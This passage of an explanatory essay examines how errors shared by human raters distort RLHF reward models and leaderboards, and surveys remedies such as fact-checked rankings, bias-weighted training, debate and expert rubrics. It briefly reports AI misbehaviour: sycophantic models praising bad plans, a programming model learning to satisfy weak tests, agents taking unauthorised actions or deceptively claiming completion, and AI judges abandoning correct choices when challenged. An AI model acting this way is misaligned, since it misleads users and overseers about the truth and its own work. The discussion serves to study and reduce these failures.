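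*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises a different objection, that some developers could test models privately on the site and publish only the scores they liked. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the paper identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. It also reports that companies with closed models got far more data from the site than open-source developers did, which made it easier to tailor a model to the voters.

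Testing many models privately can raise a company's best score through luck alone. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models, and sampling error moves each score by a typical 10 points. The highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points above the true score. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after its release. The new votes remove the benefit of luck, but a company can still gain by testing 27 different styles and choosing the one that voters find most charming.

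Arena has also kept filtering its data. It limits repeated prompts, drops votes where the user tried to find out which model was answering, and removes people whose voting looks arbitrary. Competitors have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

### Facts and votes in 2026

In July 2026, Arena began to address the main criticism with an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Its software splits answers into claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates against a set of verified claims. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. By default, the factual comparison counts for 25% of the combined ranking and votes count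 for the rest.

When only one of the two answers makes checkable claims, the method counts a tie if those claims are mostly true and a win for the other answer if they are mostly false. A model could therefore score well on factual accuracy by saying very little, but it would then lose votes.

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims in this way. In ordinary text chats, 87% of claims were true, compared with 89% when models could search the web. Text-chat answers averaged about five checkable claims each. If errors were spread evenly, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would make the actual share lower. Models were most reliable on mathematics and least reliable on law and government.

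Popularity and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation across models. Most of the top models by votes lost points as the scoring gave more weight to factual accuracy. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models tended to rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's tended to fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply.

New models did better in votes at nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more factual. The factuality of SpaceXAI's recent models improved after an earlier decline, and Meta's improved markedly between two versions but remained behind. Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about as factual over the past year, and Google's most factual models were still those of the older Gemini 2.5 series.

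The results show that a developer can't treat an improvement in votes as an improvement in accuracy. But the newer models didn't necessarily win votes by misleading people. They may have become better at coding, reasoning or giving advice, which the fact-check doesn't fully measure. The figures also predate several newer models on the site, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it launched a ranking at the end of July that uses reward models trained on millions of users' preferences. That ranking is faster to produce than one based on new votes, but it measures predicted approval, which is one step further from the truth than actual approval. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index for AI agents, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", faults that users may easily miss when they vote.

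None of these rankings directly measures sycophancy. A model can state only true facts and still praise a bad plan, and the fact-check doesn't cover opinions. To test for improvement since the GPT-4o update, researchers would need to present successive models with the same mistaken beliefs and bad plans and record how often each model agrees. They would also need to include correct beliefs and good plans, because otherwise a model that always disagreed would get a perfect score.

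## Repairing labels, modelling raters and replacing raters

Developers can try to remove labelling errors by paying for better labels, correcting for raters' mistakes when they train the reward model, giving raters help, or replacing raters with something else. Most of these remedies reduce random error, which developers can also reduce by collecting more labels. A harder test of a remedy is whether it reduces the errors that raters share, which training amplifies.

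### Better labels

In the earlier example, three quarters of the raters were hurried and went by tone, so the plain, correct answer A won only 45% of comparisons against the confident, wrong answer B. Some common remedies would change that pool's labels as follows:

| Remedy | Share of labels for A | A's reward lead |
|---|---|---|
| Collect ten times as many labels | 45% | −0.20 |
| Use the majority vote of three raters | 43% | −0.30 |
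| Remove half of the hurried raters | 54% | +0.16 |
| Give the hurried raters more time, so that a third of them check the content | 60% | +0.41 |
| Have careful raters relabel every pair | 90% | +2.20 |

A developer can find the hurried raters by repeating items. On this pair, a careful rater gives the same label twice 82% of the time and a hurried one 58%, so enough repeats would tell them apart. Repeats are cheap, but they reveal a shared error only if the raters who make it are also inconsistent, so they would miss raters who always went by tone.

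Recording raters' confidence has a similar weakness. Giving less weight to hesitant choices reduces the influence of some guesses, but it increases the influence of raters who are sure of the same misconception. Kaufmann and colleagues found little benefit in using raters' own reports of how strongly they felt.

Training raters brings their judgement closer to the trainers', so it corrects mistakes the trainers can recognise but may also pass on any that the trainers themselves can't see.

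Giving raters more time or hiring more expert raters addresses the errors they share directly, but these are the most expensive options. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from November 2025, gives contract rates of $20 to $185 an hour at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. At $100 an hour, spending ten extra minutes on each of 100,000 comparisons would cost about $1.7 million. Spending the same time on a random 500 of them would cost about $8,300 and would be enough to estimate the share of wrong labels to within four or five percentage points. This review could also show which subjects need relabelling, though it would leave the other 99,500 labels uncorrected.

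### What search and tools add

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured what raters gain from better information. The same raters labelled three similar sets of comparisons, with a different amount of help for each set. They then trained reward models on the labels and averaged each model's scores over several benchmarks. A reward model trained without the new labels scored 71.0.

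| What the raters had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task, the qualities to look for and how to judge them | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed procedure for checking answers | +3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the largest. Under the full procedure, raters had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could ask an AI assistant for its opinion, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Looking things up addresses shared error, because a search exposes a wrong date even when the answer sounds confident. Because the full procedure changed several things at once, the experiment can't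 show which change helped most.

Another experiment in the same paper compared people and AI judges at filtering existing preference data. AI judges working alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, and people raised it by 2.3. The AI judges did 0.9 points better when they could see similar comparisons that people had already labelled. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models might do better on their own.

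Liu, Zeng and colleagues used this combined method to build a dataset of 26 million comparisons. People labelled a small part of it, AI judges imitated their labelling on a larger part, and reward models helped to filter the rest. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the initial reward model.

The finished reward models also depended less on style. RM-Bench tests this by varying the style of right and wrong answers. In its hardest cases, Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model picked the right answer 49.3% of the time, about chance, and the new model of the same size did so 86.5% of the time. This looks like a large fall in shared error, although the new model was also trained on far more data.

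### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

A developer who can't afford to relabel a dataset can instead change the assumptions about how raters choose. A more general version of the Bradley-Terry formula includes a rationality parameter, ρ:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(ρ × (r(A) − r(B)))

When ρ is high, the rater nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward, and when ρ is zero, the rater picks at random. The ordinary formula sets ρ to 1 for every comparison. Papers usually call this parameter β, which already has two other meanings in RLHF.

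Choosing a different fixed value of ρ doesn't help, because it only rescales the rewards. With ρ at 0.5, B still leads in the running example, by 0.40 instead of 0.20. But if ρ varies between comparisons, those with a low ρ have less influence on the reward.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower ρ when a choice probably reflects a cognitive bias (a systematic mistake in reasoning). Their main example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

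For each comparison, an AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The weight is then

ρ = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a choice with a 28% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a 72% chance gets 0.1.

Suppose four raters judge the Linda problem and three of them get it wrong. Ordinary training puts the wrong answer ahead by ln 3, or 1.10. If the three wrong choices each have a weight of 0.1 and the right one has 0.9, the right answer leads by about 1.7. With this split, the right answer leads whenever its label has more than three times the weight of each wrong label. The estimated weight depends on the rater's choice as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the trap keeps a high weight.

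Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. They simulated raters who often preferred the biased answer, trained a reward model on the labels, and then used that reward model to train a language model. Before this training, the language model chose the right answer 42.4% of the time.

| Labels that favour the biased answer | Right answers with ordinary weights | Right answers with adjusted weights |
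|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the middle row, a quarter of the labels were right, yet ordinary training nearly eliminated right answers. With adjusted weights, the model did better than before training. Its score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness, hardly changed.

The method therefore removes shared error only where the AI judge detects the bias. Adjusting the weights added over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for four that it detected at close to chance. The judge was systematically wrong on some biases, so Horter and colleagues used 20 checked examples of each type to find and reverse those errors. They also used known answers to choose k and θ.

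Real preference labels are harder to correct than those in Horter and colleagues' test, where every question had a known answer and a named bias, and no human raters took part. When a rater prefers a confident answer about tax law, the AI judge may be unable to determine whether the answer is wrong or whether confidence influenced the choice. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism. Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty and retraining on rewritten pairs likewise require someone to name the bias beforehand.

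### Keeping raters separate

A reward model can take the rater's identity as an input and learn separate scores for each rater or type of rater, instead of discounting some labels. In the running example, it would learn that careful raters prefer A by 2.20 and hurried ones prefer B by 0.85. Averaging those scores by each group's share of the rater pool still leaves B ahead by 0.09. Separate scores remove the error only if the developer knows whose scores to use, for instance because one group did better on items with checked answers.

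Rater-specific scores are more obviously useful for matters of taste. A developer could give brief answers to people who prefer them and detailed ones to everyone else, without deciding which group is right. But the same system could learn that a user enjoys flattery and supply more of it.

These models also need many labels from each person. PRISM's average of 18 comparisons per rater is too few to learn much about an individual without also using labels from similar people.

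Estimating a single value of ρ for each rater requires less data. Horter and colleagues cite earlier methods that do this, and others that relate ρ to a rater's expertise or to signals such as the time spent on a task. Without checked answers, such a method must estimate reliability mainly from how well a rater's choices fit a reward learned from all raters. It will correctly give little weight to someone who chooses at random. But if most raters share a misconception, the few who know better will look unreliable and lose influence.

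Distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer, can capture disagreement without data on who disagreed. Besides the uses that Siththaranjan and colleagues and Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested, they could help a developer choose which pairs of answers to send to experts. Under the earlier calculation, ten minutes of expert review for each of the 10% of pairs with the widest ranges would cost about $170,000, compared with $1.7 million for reviewing every pair. This could catch errors that only some raters make, but it would miss errors that they all make.

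### When AI help misleads raters

An AI assistant can find evidence that a rater has no time to look for, or explain a subject that the rater doesn't know. But if every rater uses the same assistant, its mistakes can lead many of them to the same wrong judgment. Suppose 70% of raters would judge a claim correctly without help, so the majority of a large panel would nearly always be right. If the assistant is wrong and 60% of raters follow it, only 28% of the panel (70% of the remaining 40%) judges the claim correctly, and the majority is nearly always wrong.

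The way an assistant presents its help affects how much raters rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences with an assistant that could show evidence, reasoning, a verdict or its level of confidence. The analysis covers sentences on which the AI model was relatively unsure, which are the ones a developer would most want a person to check. Raters tended to rely too much on the verdict when it came with either the model's confidence or its evidence and reasoning. The extra information helped when the assistant was right. In those cases, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict got 86% of sentences right, and adding its confidence made little difference (84%). A developer worried about over-reliance could show the evidence without the verdict, though some raters would then reject good advice.

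*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two most likely answers instead of one. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, its top answer was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing both answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The average gain across all 122 questions was about 10 points, but people who saw the model's output still adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

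In debate, a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. The debate is meant to expose a model's mistakes before the rater decides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the gain was about the same for people with mainstream views and people sceptical of the scientific consensus.

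In a comparison group that heard from a single AI adviser arguing for one side, accuracy among people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate protected people from the kind of shared error that one persuasive adviser can cause, because a second model had the job of finding faults in the first one's case. Judges who saw a debate were still wrong about three times in ten. The claims had factual answers, so the trial doesn't show whether debate would help raters judge tone or style.

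Replacing the human judge in a debate with a cheaper, weaker AI model could lose the benefit of debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate led people, but not weaker models, to correct their judgments.

### Written principles and AI judges

A developer can also write its preferences down as principles and have an AI judge apply them. The judge reads two answers alongside a principle, such as "prefer the answer that is more honest about uncertainty", and picks the answer that fits it better. It can label thousands of pairs an hour and doesn't get tired.

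Someone still has to write the principles and decide which takes priority when they conflict. The judge is usually a language model trained partly on human approval. If its raters favoured a confident tone, it may be lenient when applying the honesty principle to confident answers. It may also abandon a correct choice when someone objects, as Wu found. Fatigue and hurry no longer affect the labels directly, but they can still have an indirect effect, because the judge learned from raters who may have been tired or rushed.

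Averaging several scores from the same judge can reduce random error, but every score still contains the judge's biases. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 0 to 9 and trained a smaller model on 30,000 preference pairs built from the scores. The trained model did 1.9 points worse when they averaged five scores per answer than when they used a single score generated without randomness.

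More detailed instructions didn't help either. The trained model averaged 43.45 points across five benchmarks when the judge scored one answer at a time with simple instructions. It averaged 40.33 when the judge compared pairs, explained its choices and followed detailed guidelines for each task. Simple comparisons gave 41.47, so much of the difference came from comparing pairs. The most detailed guidelines lowered the score by 0.9 points compared with more general ones. Language models wrote the detailed guidelines, so this result is weak evidence about guidelines written by professionals.

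The results on individual benchmarks also suggest that training on an AI judge's choices may improve AI judges' approval of a model more than its accuracy. With the best method, the trained model gained 14 points on WildBench and 20 on Arena-Hard, which AI judges score, but only two to three points on Eurus and LiveBench, which mostly check for correct answers. The scales differ, though, and training on chat preferences may simply help more with chat.

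### Rubrics written by professionals

A rubric replaces a general impression with a list of specific requirements. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), published by The Verge, describes how AI companies pay lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write these lists. In its example, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, one question concerns an unresponsive neighbour. An answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and there are 16 other criteria.

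If all 19 criteria count equally, an answer that meets 12 of them scores 63%. Training produces too many answers for professionals to grade by hand, so an AI judge usually checks each criterion.

Rubrics reduce random error because they combine many small judgements. If the judge is wrong about each criterion 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the total is typically off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 30 for a single yes-or-no judgement. Rubrics can also reduce some shared errors. A confident tone won't earn the point for mentioning CPR, and checking each criterion separately limits how much an overall impression can affect the score.

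The expert can still introduce errors by leaving things out of the rubric. An answer that met all 19 criteria but added a dangerous instruction would get full marks unless the rubric also deducted points for harmful advice. A list of things to include also favours long answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Averaging doesn't correct an omission, because the same rubric applies to every answer to that question. A question effectively has only one rater if one person wrote its rubric without review.

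Developers are still investing heavily in rubrics. According to people in the data industry who spoke to Dzieza and Field, laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. Writing one often takes ten hours or more. If each took ten hours and the professionals writing them earned $100 an hour, 100,000 rubrics would cost $100 million. These orders show that developers expect rubrics to work, but a controlled comparison with preference labels would be stronger evidence that they do.

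### How paid experts' work has changed

Experts used to spend most of their time choosing between answers. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes work divided into more stages. Some people write prompts and checklists, others grade the checklists, and others write an ideal answer or set out the reasoning behind it. Some projects accept only tasks that current models fail, so workers must first find a model's weaknesses.

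The workforce is large and often well paid. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. It pays poets $150 an hour, according to an interview with its chief executive, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations with Tyler).

But many of these experts work under the same pressures as earlier raters. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding while deadlines got shorter and pay fell. Some turned off the monitoring software and finished tasks without pay. One screenwriter, whose account Longreads excerpted, was hired for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

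A retail expert was hired to write requests that an AI model would fail to handle. Her time target fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She turned to Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT for help, and used another chatbot to make the result sound more human. Data companies forbid this because they are selling human expertise. The same shortcut would do more damage to a rubric. If a hurried lawyer had a chatbot draft the criteria for a good legal brief, the rubric would contain the chatbot's criteria, although the developer was paying for a lawyer's.

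### What automatic checks leave to people

Automatic checks give the most protection against shared error. A confident tone doesn't affect a program that compares a mathematics answer with the known solution, and neat comments don't help faulty code pass a test suite. The result doesn't depend on a rater's fatigue or background either.

People still choose the tasks and write the tests, and a model can learn to satisfy a weak test, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did. Tests for office tasks can be weak too. Dzieza and Field give the example of an AI agent that sends an email, where checking only that the email was sent would miss a wrong attachment.

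There is a good case that automatic checks are making biased approval less important. Dzieza and Field attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to training with such checks, and developers are trying to extend it to other fields. More of a model's training then depends on whether its answer was right and less on whether someone liked it. Better knowledge and reasoning could also limit the harm from the remaining human labels, because training amplifies an error that raters share less when the model already knows the answer.

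Programs can't check many of the things users care about. No test can establish that a legal brief is good, and law has so far been harder to verify than software engineering. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning is poorly suited to "multiple conflicting values that need to coexist". Safety often involves such conflicts. For example, a parent checking a cupboard and a person at risk of self-harm might both ask how much of a medicine is dangerous. The parent needs a clear answer, and the person at risk needs a different one. A program can check whether the dose in an answer is correct, but it can't determine which of the two answers to give.

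Progress on checkable tasks doesn't automatically carry over to tone. OpenAI had already released o1, a model known for its reasoning in mathematics and coding, when it shipped the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Edwin Chen of Surge AI says demand for older kinds of human data is still growing alongside demand for rubrics, though his company profits from selling both.

Many tasks need both automated checks and human judgement. When a model tutors mathematics, a program can check whether an answer is correct, but someone has to decide whether the model should give it to a student who asked only for a hint.
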